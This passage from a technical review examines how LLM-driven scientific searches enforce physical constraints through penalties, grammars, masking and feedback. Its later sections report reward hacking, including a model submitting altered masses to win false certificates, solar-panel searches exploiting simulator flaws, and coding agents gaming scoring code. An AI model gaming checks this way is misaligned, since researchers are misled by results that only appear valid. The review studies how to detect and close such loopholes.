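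λ > (*S*invalid − *S*valid)/*v* = (4.0 − 2.3)/1 = 1.7.

Because *v* is in the denominator, a smaller violation requires a larger λ to offset the same gain in score. If another candidate reached 4.0 with a violation of only 0.1, λ would have to exceed 17. A search with a moderate λ can therefore settle on candidates that break the law slightly and gain more score than the penalty removes.

A fixed penalty avoids this problem. PySR, a widely used program for symbolic regression, by default adds 1,000 to the error of any formula with inconsistent units, however small the inconsistency. This penalty works like a gate as long as the formulas' errors are much smaller than 1,000. If the target is a pressure in pascals, squared errors can reach the millions, and the penalty then has little effect.

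Penalties suit aims that allow some trade-off. The *MadEvolve* search had to improve results at small scales without harming those at large scales, which were the main scientific target. Its designers added penalties that set a minimum acceptable correlation at large scales. A penalty can also serve as a training signal for the model, as in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026).

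### Rules built into the language

Another option is to make invalid candidates impossible to write. In *Physical Symbolic Optimization*, Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) generated equations symbol by symbol in a way that guaranteed correct units.

The usual technique for language models is masking. A model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Before each choice, the program sets to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid result impossible, and rescales the rest. Masking wastes no proposals, but it can produce a different distribution of results than a gate does.

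In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model writes five binary digits at random, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. Any string starting with 1 is valid, but the only valid string starting with 0 is 00000, which makes 17 valid strings. A gate gives each of them probability 1/17. With masking, both first digits are allowed, so half of all strings start with 0, and the mask then forces their other four digits to be 0 too. The string 00000 therefore gets probability 1/2, 8.5 times its share under a gate, and each of the other 16 valid strings gets 1/32.

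The same can happen with equations. If only one ending would give a partly written formula the right units, masking will produce that formula too often.

To correct the distortion, the program would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid output. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The corrected probabilities of 0 and 1 as the first digit are therefore in the ratio 1 to 16, as under a gate. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general result that masking reproduces the model's distribution over valid outputs only if the program weights tokens this way.

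Nobody can calculate these chances exactly for real models. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate them. On grammars for logic formulas and database queries, the gap from the correct distribution was four to five times smaller with this method than with plain masking, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long. They did not test it on physical formulas. In a search, the evaluator still ranks whatever the model writes, so the main harm from masking is probably a loss of variety, as in the example, where half of all proposals are the same string.

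### Forbidden and discouraged combinations

A rule in the language doesn't have to be absolute. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula generator that uses a recurrent neural network, a much smaller kind of model than a language model. The program sets the probability of an unusual combination of operators to zero if it breaks established rules for writing formulas or causes numerical trouble, such as the exponential of a logarithm. Combinations that are merely rare keep a small probability ε, so that the search might still discover a new law.

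To find out what is rare, Huang and colleagues collected formulas from 10,000 papers in each of four fields: physics, biology, chemistry and engineering. They trained the generator to maximise

reward − ℓ × (average distance from the frequencies in the papers),

and reduced the weight ℓ as training went on, so that the data gradually mattered more than the habits of earlier scientists. On benchmarks in physics and biology, the generator recovered more formulas with this prior knowledge than without it. In a separate test on a formula inspired by fluid dynamics, it gained little, which Huang and colleagues attribute to bias in the prior.

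Frequencies in papers reflect how scientists write, which may not match how nature works. Some of the absolute rules aren't laws of physics either. One forbids an exponential inside another exponential. The Gompertz curve, a standard description of tumour growth, has the form exp(−*b* exp(−*ct*)), so this generator could never produce it as a function of time.

### SymLang: units in the grammar, conservation in the score

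SymLang, which Baig and Gillani published in March 2026, uses both a grammar and a penalty. In its grammar, every part of a formula has a type, which records its units and how it behaves under certain symmetries. The program works out the types from the smallest parts upward and allows a combination only if they match. Besides units, the grammar can enforce:

- Parity. A symmetric restoring force reverses when the displacement reverses, so *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*). The grammar then blocks cosines and even powers unless an odd factor multiplies them.
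- Rotation. If no direction is special, a formula can use lengths and dot products but not a single coordinate.
- Time. If the law itself doesn't change with time, the symbol *t* isn't available.

The 71.3% of expression trees that these rules and the unit rules remove never reach the stage where the program fits constants.

The program handles conservation laws with a penalty instead of building them into the grammar. If a nearly constant quantity *I* varies, the program adds η∑(d*I*/d*t*)², summed over the measured points, to the fitting error. It chooses η so that this term makes up less than 5% of the total on validation data. The program can therefore select a formula that breaks the conservation law if it fits slightly better.

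A grammar is better suited to enforcing correct units than energy conservation, because the units of a formula follow from the units of its parts. Energy conservation depends on several equations at once. In the earlier spring example, *kxv* from one equation cancelled −*kxv* from the other, and no rule about one equation alone could guarantee that.

A different language can solve this. The model could write an energy function *H*(*q*, *p*), and the program could derive the equations of motion from it using Hamilton's equations. Then

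d*H*/d*t* = (∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0

for every *H* the model can write, provided that *H* doesn't depend explicitly on time. The price is that a plain version of this language cannot express friction.

Baig and Gillani tested SymLang on 133 simulated systems with known equations: 31 from classical mechanics, 22 from electrodynamics, 19 from thermodynamics, 28 from population dynamics and 33 nonlinear oscillators. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds. With 10% noise, SymLang recovered the exact form of the equation in 83.7% of cases, compared with 61.3% for PySR, the next best method. They also removed parts of SymLang one at a time.

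| Version | Exact recovery | Prediction error outside the training range | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SymLang | 83.7% | 0.063 | 1 |
| Without the typed grammar | 66.2% | 0.114 | 4.2 |
| Without the language model (random formulas from the grammar) | 72.4% | 0.089 | 3.7 |
| Without the conservation penalty | 79.8% | 0.079 | 0.9 |

Of these parts, the grammar made the largest difference. But the comparison is with no check at all, so it doesn't show that a grammar is better than a gate. Writing proposals takes less than 5% of SymLang's run time, and most of the extra time without the grammar went into fitting nonsensical formulas. If only 28.7% of proposals were valid, the same share as among all trees, a gate would need 1/0.287 ≈ 3.5 times as many proposals, which would add at most 2.5 × 5% = 12.5% to the run time. A gate should therefore save most of that extra time too.

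The recovery rates may also be too high, because Baig and Gillani fine-tuned the language model on simulations from two public collections, the Feynman benchmark and BioModels, and drew some of the test systems from the same collections. This overlap casts less doubt on the effect of the grammar, because the versions with and without the grammar used the same language model.

The drift figures of 0.0031 for SymLang and 0.187 for PySR come from trajectories that started outside the training range. On the same test, drift was 0.164 for DSR (a method that learns to write formulas by reinforcement learning), 0.209 for AI Feynman and 0.312 for SINDy. Baig and Gillani credit the grammar for the improvement, but the grammar doesn't enforce conservation, and they give no drift figures for the versions without the grammar or the penalty. SymLang may have drifted less partly because it found the right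 equation more often, since an exactly recovered equation conserves whatever the true one does.

### LLM-PySR: the model plans and fixed code decides

In LLM-PySR, the system that Xie and colleagues used for their comparison, the language model writes a search plan that lists up to five input variables, the operators to use, some new combinations of variables and a maximum depth for the formulas. Fixed code removes unsafe or redundant items from the plan, and then PySR writes and fits the formulas. The model has to state the units of each new combination, but the code recalculates them and uses its own result. If the data come with units, the code passes those to PySR as further constraints.

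A plan is binding within its round. If it leaves out the sine, no formula in that round can contain one. Xie and colleagues call the resulting loss pruning bias:

pruning bias = (lowest error possible within the plan) − (lowest error possible without it).

It's zero if the best formula is still available. The model can revise its plan over up to ten rounds, so it can restore in a later round what it omitted in an earlier one. An omission from a fixed grammar lasts for the whole run.

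On the 74 textbook equations, 95.8% of LLM-PySR's predictions were within 10% of the true value, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone. When the language model wrote the formulas itself, the figure was 89.2%, and it used about five times as many tokens as LLM-PySR. The lead over PySR alone may partly reflect a longer search, because the listed settings give PySR alone 200 iterations and LLM-PySR up to ten rounds of 100 to 500. Xie and colleagues also didn't test LLM-PySR without its unit rules, so the results support dividing the work between model and code but don't measure what the unit rules contribute.

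### A penalty that turns into a gate

Sometimes a search does better if it tolerates invalid candidates for a while. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about "pseudo-equations", formulas that fit the data well but contradict known science. The paper formally defines a pseudo-equation as a formula with almost no error on the training data but a large error in general. That describes any overfitted formula, including one that breaks no scientific principle, so the scientific content has to come from the rules that the program checks.

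Their system, PG-SR, has a checker that returns only pass or fail. A formula that passes gets a score *s* between 0.4 and 1.6, depending on how well it fits compared with others in its group. A formula that fails gets

(1 − φ)*s* − 1.2φ, with φ = (60^*t* − 1)/59,

where *t* is the fraction of the run completed. At the start φ is 0, so breaking a rule costs nothing. Halfway through, φ is only 0.11, and the best-fitting formula that fails still scores 1.28, more than most formulas that pass. At *t* = 0.8 it scores 0.39, just below the worst formula that passes, and at the end every failing formula scores −1.2. In the last fifth of the run, then, the penalty ranks candidates as a gate would.

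Xiao and colleagues compared this schedule with discarding rule-breaking proposals from the start, using data on the growth of *E. coli*. Within the range of the training data, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.00132 with the schedule and 0.00128 without it. Outside that range, the error was 0.00159 with the schedule and 0.298 without it, almost 190 times as large.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a search may have to pass through invalid formulas to get from a poor valid formula to a good one. A search that rewrites earlier candidates can't do this if a gate discards the invalid ones. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one data set, and they report the best of several runs for each method. The result does show that a formula can pass every rule and still predict badly.

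A program can get this benefit and keep the guarantee of a gate if it lets invalid candidates serve as parents for new ones and applies the gate only to what it reports at the end.

### A model-written rule for rubber

In *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the checks. The task was to find a formula for the energy *W* stored in stretched rubber. Given a short description of the material type, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote code for three kinds of constraint.

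First, it replaced the measured stretches with two quantities, here called *J*₁ and *J*₂, which are zero for unstretched rubber and don't change when the sample is rotated, so any formula in *J*₁ and *J*₂ gives the same energy at every orientation. It also removed sines and cosines from the list of operators, because rubber stiffens steadily and doesn't oscillate as it stretches. Both constraints are built into the language in which candidates are written.

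The third constraint was that *W* must be convex, meaning that its graph curves upward like a bowl. Engineers want this because a simulation of a rubber part can break down where the energy curves the wrong way. The code forms a matrix from the second derivatives of *W* and requires its determinant and trace not to be negative. For any quantity *Q* that must not be negative, the program adds a penalty proportional to

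(1/*M*) ∑ max(0, −*Q*ⱼ)²,

where *Q*ⱼ is the value at the *j*th of *M* sampled points.

Wu and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but a penalty is a soft one. It also has gaps, because a formula can curve the wrong way between the sampled points. To deal with this, they had a language model review the algebra of the best formulas. They rejected a formula with a mean squared error of 0.006 because it wasn't convex, and chose one with an error of 0.008:

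*W* = 0.031(3.75*J*₁ + *J*₂) + *J*₁/(77.9 − 1.05*J*₁).

A one-line symbolic check would have been enough for this formula. Its only nonzero second derivative is 163.6/(77.9 − 1.05*J*₁)³, which is positive at every point where *J*₁ is below about 74.2. At that value the energy becomes infinite, which represents the limit of how far the rubber can stretch.

Wu and colleagues also ran the formula in an engineering simulation of a notched sheet stretched to three times its length. The simulation finished, whereas one using the three-term Ogden model, a standard industrial formula, failed where the rubber was squeezed to about 16% of its thickness. The simulation is a useful independent test of the formula, but it covers only one shape.

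This does not test the rule, which can accept a physically wrong formula. The formula *W* = −*J*₁ has no curvature, so its determinant and trace are both zero and it passes. But its energy falls as the rubber stretches, so the rubber would stretch by itself. The search would reject such a formula because it fits the data badly, not because of the check.

### Who writes the rule, and who checks it

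The systems differ in where their rules come from and in what would reveal a mistake.

| System | Source of the rules | What could expose a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| SymLang | The user names the symmetries that apply | Tests on the data for parity and time |
| LLM-PySR | Programmers wrote fixed rules for units; the model writes each plan | Poor fits, which can prompt a new plan |
| Huang and colleagues | Earlier research and counts from published formulas | Benchmarks with known answers |
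| PG-SR | A model suggests principles and later writes the code | Experts, who compare the principles with the data before the model writes the code |
| Wu and colleagues | A model writes both the principles and the code | A model's review of the best formulas and a simulation |

Even a strict check can depend on a guess. SymLang enforces parity if a measure of asymmetry in noisy data falls below 0.05. In *InsightSR* (2026), a language model infers any units that the problem description leaves out, and the program then enforces them for the rest of the search. The unit arithmetic is exact, but if the model infers the wrong units, the check would consistently reject correct formulas.

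Even a rule that experts have approved can exclude the correct equation. One of PG-SR's rules for a test oscillator is that damping must oppose the velocity. The equation that generated the data includes the terms −0.5*v*³ and −0.5*xv*. When *x* is negative, −0.5*xv* pushes in the direction of motion, and at *x* = −0.5 it outweighs −0.5*v*³ at any speed below about 0.7. A check that applied the rule at every point would therefore reject the true equation. PG-SR still had the lowest error of all the methods on this oscillator, so its code may have tested the rule only loosely.

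Xiao and colleagues also gave the *E. coli* search deliberately false rules, which put the best growth at 15 °C and pH 4 instead of 37 °C and pH 7. The error rose to about that of a search with no rules, a result they attribute to the gradual schedule. By the end of the run, however, that schedule would rank a correct formula that broke a false rule below every formula that obeyed the rule. Their proof that rules improve predictions on new data also assumes that the true formula satisfies every rule.

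Programmers can test a check by running it on formulas already known to be right or wrong. Testing the damping rule on the oscillator's true equation would have shown whether the rule was too strict, and *W* = −*J*₁ shows that the convexity rule is too weak. The position of the check affects how easy it is to notice a faulty check during a search. With a penalty, a correct candidate that breaks a bad rule still appears in the records with a high raw score. A gate can log the candidates it rejects, but without scores. With a grammar, the model never writes the candidate, so there is no record of it to inspect.

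## Does a rejected model reformulate its proposal, or look for a way round the rule?

After a rejection, a search program usually shows the model its failed candidate and asks for another. The next candidate can differ from the failed one in four ways. Suppose a check rejects the earlier heat engine, whose stated efficiency of 65% between 600 K and 300 K exceeds the 50% limit.

| Response | Example | Result |
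|---|---|---|
| New idea | A fuel cell, which doesn't run on a temperature difference | The Carnot limit no longer applies |
| Local repair | The same engine with its hot side at 900 K | The limit rises to 67%, and the design passes |
| Cosmetic change | The same engine with renamed parts or a claim of 64% | The check rejects it again |
| New loophole | The same engine with its temperatures entered in degrees Celsius | The formula gives a limit of 92%, and the impossible design passes |

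A repaired design and one that exploits a loophole both pass the check, so telling them apart takes separate evidence, such as a second simulator or an expert who reads the design. A model can exploit a loophole without any intention to cheat. If it produces many different revisions and the program keeps the best-scoring ones that pass, some of those will exploit loopholes, even if the changes were random.

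### What a rejection message can contain

The least informative rejection message is a bare "no". A check can also name the broken rule ("second law of thermodynamics") or give the size of the violation ("claimed 65%, limit 50%"). For an equation, it can give a counterexample, a specific case in which the equation fails. If a proposed equation gives an oscillator a friction coefficient of −0.5 kg/s, one counterexample is a speed of 2 m/s, at which the oscillator gains 2 joules per second with nothing driving it. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026), each rejection lists the type of violation, the actual value, the limit and the excess.

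The largest measured benefit from detailed messages comes from a study of software requirements. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas, checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements. Without feedback, 55.4% of the answers passed. When the message named the violated requirements, 80.0% passed. When it also included a counterexample, all but one passed (98.5%).

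These counterexamples were unusually helpful. Each was a machine state that met every requirement but contradicted the model's answer. If the model had wrongly left an alarm off, the counterexample showed a state with the alarm on, which revealed part of the correct answer. A counterexample to a physics formula shows where the formula fails, but not how to correct it.

In another experiment, telling the model only whether its proposal had passed or failed gave about three quarters of the improvement that the most detailed feedback gave. *GraphInstruct* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, construct networks of points and links to a specification, with three rounds of revision. Average quality was 0.749 when the model simply tried again, 0.795 when a program reported pass or fail, 0.802 when the feedback named the kind of constraint that had failed, and about 0.810 when it gave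 the expected and actual values.

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its system, PHACT, a language model proposes a design and ordinary code checks whether it obeys the relevant equations. Vyas and Stoev varied the message sent after a rejection and counted how many rounds Gemini 2.5 Flash needed on average to produce a valid design.

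| Task | Size of the violation | Corrected value from a formula | Correction traced back to a specific input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical filter | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Drug particles that must not clump | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| DNA strand with two linked requirements | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.70 |

For the filter, the model can calculate the right resistance directly from *R* = 1/(2π*fC*), so a detailed message adds nothing. The drug task has so many valid solutions that the first proposal usually passes. In the DNA task, a change that fixes one requirement can break the other, and the detailed message cuts the number of rounds by about a third. Detail seems to help when the model can't easily work out the correction, although three tasks are few to generalise from.

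Giving the proposing model more text doesn't always improve the results. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a search for better software around a language model. The search's best accuracy on a text-classification task was 41.0% when the proposing model saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 57.0% when it saw full records of each run. The summaries probably didn't help because a summary hides which step went wrong.

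Part of the benefit of feedback may come from having more attempts. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% for the model's first answers to 79.7% for the final proofs selected after it revised them using messages from a proof checker. In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) controlled for the number of attempts by giving two methods the same maximum number of calls to the model. The task was to find a logical formula that classifies every object correctly in several small artificial worlds. One method repeated the original prompt, while the other showed the model its best formula so far and the objects it misclassified, and also used ordinary code to try small edits to the formula. The second method solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points, though the experiment doesn't separate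 the effect of showing the misclassified objects from that of the edits.

Batzoglou also reports that models working from a fixed list of cases often wrote long formulas that treated each training world as a special case. Such a formula can classify every listed object correctly and still miss the general rule. The equivalent in physics would be an equation with an extra term that cancels the energy error only at the states the check has reported.

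### Revisions that repeat themselves

A model can fail to fix its output even when the feedback is complete and correct. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check exactly, such as a required number of words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, met them in 17.4%.

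Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, which is the extreme case of a cosmetic change. In the length tasks, models also misapplied correct messages. Some cut too many words when told to cut, added too few when told to add, or left the length as it was. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently more exact.

Jiang and colleagues then took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted the earlier drafts and messages from the prompt, leaving only the current draft and its violations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs whose next draft broke the repetition rose by 42 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 points because the new drafts often failed too. A tree search can instead abandon a candidate and extend a different one.

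These tasks involve no physics, and the strongest models have nearly solved them. Models fail more often on engineering tasks. In *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), OpenAI's o3 passed almost 60% of design tasks after ten rounds of feedback, but models failed the tasks on analogue circuits. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that feedback from a stress simulation helped models correct mechanical parts that were too weak or too heavy, but that results became less stable with more rounds.

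### A language model as inspector

Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, tested whether a second language model can police the first. A model called the Creator writes a neural network that predicts how an elastic material responds to stretching. Another, the Inspector, reads the code and judges it against nine constraints:

1. Stretching the material and returning it to its starting shape neither creates nor destroys energy.
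2. The internal stress is symmetric, as the balance of angular momentum requires.
3. Rotating the stretched sample doesn't change its energy.
4. The energy has the same symmetries as the material, for example around the direction of its fibres.
5. The energy is polyconvex, a condition on its curvature that keeps the material stable.
6. The energy becomes infinite as the volume shrinks to zero or grows without limit.
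7. The energy is zero when the material is at rest.
8. The stress is zero when the material is at rest.
9. The energy is never negative.

If the Inspector finds a violation, it names the constraint, gives a reason and sends the design back. If it finds none, the program exports the design. No design can violate the sixth constraint, because all the materials in the study keep a constant volume.

Tacke and colleagues checked whether the exported designs were valid by running numerical validators, ordinary code that tests each constraint on many stretches and rotations. Any violation the validators find is certain, but a design that passes could still fail in a case they didn't sample. In a third version of the experiment, the Inspector could call these validators itself, with instructions to do so only when unsure.

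| Model in both roles | Creator alone | With Inspector | Inspector with access to validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Each percentage is the share of 120 exported designs that passed all the validators. The designs came from ten runs on each of four data sets, covering brain tissue, rubber and pig skin, with three designs per run. Even if the designs were independent, a rise from 90% to 95% would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

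The Inspector's record also makes it hard to credit the Inspector with the improvement for Opus. When the Opus Inspector flagged designs without using validators, 97% of the flagged designs that were tested were valid. It caused about one extra design per run, so it flagged roughly one design in four. If only 3% of those flags were right, it caught real violations in less than 1% of all designs, far too few to explain a five-point rise. The extra rewriting may have helped in some other way.

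The same problem affects the repair figures. The Opus Creator resolved 90% of new violations in the next round and the Kimi Creator 72%, but the Inspector decided what counted as resolved, so the figures measure how quickly the Creator and the Inspector came to agree. For Opus, many of these "repairs" must have been changes to designs that had nothing wrong with them, and a cosmetic change or a better code comment might have been enough to pass.

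Kimi's results are more convincing. Its Inspector tended to accept invalid designs, but with the validators available, the share of valid designs rose from 60% to 83%. Kimi usually called either all of the validators or none. When it called them all, their results in effect determined which designs it rejected. Opus usually called only one or two, and in a few cases it called none for a constraint it had wrongly judged to be satisfied. If the validators had been compulsory, every exported design would have passed them, but Tacke and colleagues left them optional to measure what the models understood.

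### Changing the question to pass the check

PHACT leaves the verdict to code, but in an early form it had a loophole. Vyas and Stoev gave the model goals that are impossible to meet. In one, two orbiting bodies have fixed masses of 36 and 29 times the Sun's, and the model has to verify that their chirp mass is 50. The chirp mass is the combination

*M*c = (*m*₁*m*₂)^(3/5) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)^(1/5),

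which controls how fast the frequency of their gravitational waves rises. For these bodies it is 28.1, so the right response is to declare the goal impossible.

The checking code took the two masses from the model's submission. In 10 of 15 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a certificate by submitting different masses. For instance, two bodies of 57.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of 50 solar masses. The equation and arithmetic were correct, but the certificate was for a different system from the one in question.

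Vyas and Stoev closed the loophole by having the code read the fixed masses from the goal and calculate the chirp mass itself. The model could then write only the quantities that a designer is free to choose. A further 45 trials on such goals produced no false certificates. The design of the interface matters more than the number of trials, because the model no longer had any way to submit other masses. The change also left some trials without a verdict.

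The same model usually made genuine repairs when the goal was achievable. On 50 feasible goals in five areas of physics and engineering, it produced 26 valid designs without the checking code and 44 with it, typically after one or two checks. In three other runs it read the rejection and submitted nothing more. The comparison suggests that the model is most likely to exploit a loophole when no valid answer exists, though the two sets of goals differ in other ways. Letting a search end with "impossible" may therefore help. When Vyas and Stoev allowed this answer without any checking code, the model produced valid-looking designs for 2 of 25 impossible goals, down from 7, but it also refused four goals that it could have met.

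### The solar-panel search

After Brenner and colleagues closed one loophole in their search, the search found another. They were looking for the three-dimensional arrangement of solar panels above a flat roof that would collect the most energy in one day. When the sun is only 20° above the horizon, a panel lying flat receives about a third of the light it would receive if it faced the sun. Bernardi and colleagues had shown in 2012 that upright structures, such as an open cube lined with panels, can collect several times more energy from the same area of roof.

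Google's coding agent Antigravity first reproduced the 2012 results from the original code and corrected several small errors in it. ERA then searched for better shapes. The language model wrote a function that returned a list of triangles, each one a panel. The simulator modelled 21 June in Boston. At six-minute intervals of simulated time, it traced a ray from each small piece of panel towards the sun to check whether another panel blocked it. It then calculated the absorbed light, followed reflections for one bounce and added up the energy.

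The first search found designs about four times better than a flat plate. In the best, candidate 104, panels floated in mid-air about 10 metres up, and light could pass beneath them to other panels. The simulator did not model weight, so it treated a floating panel like any other.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity test:

1. Round the coordinates of every corner, so that corners in almost the same place count as one.
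2. Put every triangle that touches the ground on a list.
3. Add each triangle that shares a corner with one already on the list, and repeat until there are no more to add.
4. Compare the length of the list with the total number of triangles. If any are missing, part of the structure is floating, and the design receives a large penalty.

This tests whether the panels are connected, which is only a small part of what determines whether a structure can stand. A huge panel attached to the rest by one corner would pass.

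With the test in place, the search again found high-scoring designs, which contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels separated by tiny gaps. The ray tracer missed surfaces this close together, so light passed through solid panels and several panels collected the same light. It may have missed them because many ray tracers ignore anything extremely close to a ray's starting point, to prevent rounding errors from making a surface block itself.

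Brenner and colleagues also mention designs that placed panels outside the permitted space to avoid the shadows. They added strict limits on position and penalties for overlapping panels, and warned in the prompt that any coordinate outside the limits would reduce the score to zero.

Each of these rules came after the exploit it was meant to stop. Antigravity and a human expert examined the top designs, decided which were physically impossible, changed the simulator or the scoring, and reran the search. The model that proposed the designs did not have to recognise or repair an error. The method depends on somebody noticing each exploit, since it appears in the search results only as a high score.

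The patched searches produced these designs:

| Design | Panel area allowed, relative to the base | Energy in one day (mW·h) | Relative to the flat plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plate | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted Sawtooth | 3 | 1,837.8 | 1.82 |
| High Table | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from 2012 | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central divider | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
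| Tilted Waffle | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The High Table has vertical walls on the east and west, a flat roof and open ends. It collects 89% as much energy as the open cube with 40% less panel area. The cavity collects 2.9% more energy than the cube under the same area limit. The Waffle, a grid of upright walls and tilted partitions, can use four times as much panel area as the cavity but collects slightly less energy because its panels shade one another.

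These shapes are based on different ideas, but it isn't clear that the rejections caused the change. Each new search could have found them once the exploits no longer ranked first.

### An energy ceiling for the panels

Floating panels violate statics because nothing balances their weight. An energy check wouldn't rule out floating, since a panel absorbs the same light whether or not a post holds it up. But a separate calculation from the published inputs, which is not part of Brenner and colleagues' work, shows that a fourfold gain would violate conservation of energy.

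All the direct sunlight that reaches panels inside a box has to enter the box first. The power entering it is the strength of the sunlight, *I*, times the area of the shadow that a solid box would cast on a screen facing the sun. For a box with a square base of side *L* and a height *H*, that gives

*P* ≤ *I* [*L*²*s*up + *LH*(|*s*east| + |*s*north|)],

where *s*up, *s*east and *s*north are the components of an arrow of length 1 that points at the sun. A flat plate on the base receives only the first term, *IL*²*s*up.

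Brenner and colleagues' description of the model gives a box 20 m wide and 10 m high, but their prompt allows a height of 20 m. The shadow areas for both are:

| Height of the sun | Flat plate | Box 10 m high | Box 20 m high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71° (noon) | 378 m² | 443 m² | 508 m² |
| 20° (morning) | 137 m² | 364 m² | 592 m² |

The tall box gains most when the sun is low, but sunlight is also weaker then. With the paper's formula for the strength of sunlight, the lower box can receive at most 1.59 times as much light as the flat plate over a whole day, and the taller box at most 2.18 times. The flat plate also loses about 16% of its light to reflection in this model. All panels convert absorbed light with the same efficiency, so if the boxes' panels lost none to reflection, the lower box could produce up to 1.59/0.84 ≈ 1.89 times as much electricity as the flat plate, and the taller box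 up to 2.59 times.

The taller box appears to be the right one. The reported yields are far too small for a roof 20 m wide, but they fit a model with a 35 mm base. The Waffle's channels are about 1.75 mm wide and 20 times as deep, or 35 mm, so its box is as high as it is wide. The scale doesn't affect the ratios. Four of the five three-dimensional designs in the table would exceed the lower box's ceiling, while all five fit under the taller box's ceiling of 2.59. The best design reaches 89% of that ceiling, so no design in the same box could beat it by more than about 13%.

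The first search's fourfold gain exceeds both ceilings. Missing supports can't explain that, so either some panels were outside the box or the simulator counted some light more than once. Brenner and colleagues describe both faults but don't say how much each contributed to the score. With a ceiling calculated in advance, they could have rejected the design before anyone had thought of floating panels.

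The ceiling would still miss a floating design that collected 2.4 times as much as the flat plate. It would also miss two flat plates stacked so closely that each received full sunlight, because their combined gain would be only 2. A tighter check would use the shadow of the design itself instead of the shadow of the box. The two stacked plates cast the same shadow as one, so the check would catch any double counting larger than the allowance for reflection. The program would have to calculate that shadow without the faulty ray tracer.

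### How often searches find loopholes

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them involving loopholes. Such a collection shows the variety of loopholes but not how common they are.

Reports from users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search program for algorithms, suggest that workarounds are routine. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months, and describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, the program being evolved defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. Another user said that often, when a search seemed to be going well, "it was cheating."

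AlphaEvolve's designers added a critique agent, a language model that checks the scoring code for known weaknesses before a search begins. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. Users typically ran a short trial, looked at what the search had exploited, rewrote the scoring and started again, much as Brenner and colleagues did. One user said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

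Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents wrote programs that exploited the scoring. The programs had to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 without overlap, making the sum of the radii as large as possible. A separate agent read each candidate program and excluded those that exploited the scoring. It flagged about 8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates in one set-up and 17% in another, but none of those from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

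Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the agent that flagged exploits was the weaker model, which may have missed some. But the same pattern appeared in the runs without that agent, where GPT-5.2-Codex reached reported scores above ten billion while the weaker model's top scores were all plausible.

A score of ten billion is easy to reject. The circles don't overlap, so their total area π∑*r*² is at most 1. For 26 numbers, (∑*r*)² is never more than 26∑*r*², so

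∑*r* ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

In the runs without the flagging agent, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best result. The best valid packings scored about 2.636, so a false score of 2.7 would pass either limit and look like a new record.

Excluding the exploits didn't improve the best valid packing. In one set-up GPT-5.2-Codex reached 2.63599 with or without the flagging agent, and in the other it reached 2.63110 with the agent and 2.63599 without it. Each result is the best of only two runs. The unfiltered searches still found good packings, but the candidate they reported as best was an invalid exploit.

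## Which false claims pass every conservation check?

A candidate must obey the applicable conservation laws to be correct, but obeying them does not guarantee correctness, because many wrong descriptions conserve the same totals as the right one.

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how many wrong candidates also pass. Suppose a share *c* of candidates is correct, all of these pass, and a share *q* of the wrong ones passes too. Among the candidates that pass, the correct share is

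*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

If *c* = 1% of candidates are correct and *q* = 10% of the wrong ones pass the check, the share of passing candidates that are correct is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%. The check removes nine tenths of the wrong candidates, but about ten in eleven of the candidates that pass are wrong.

### Wrong forces

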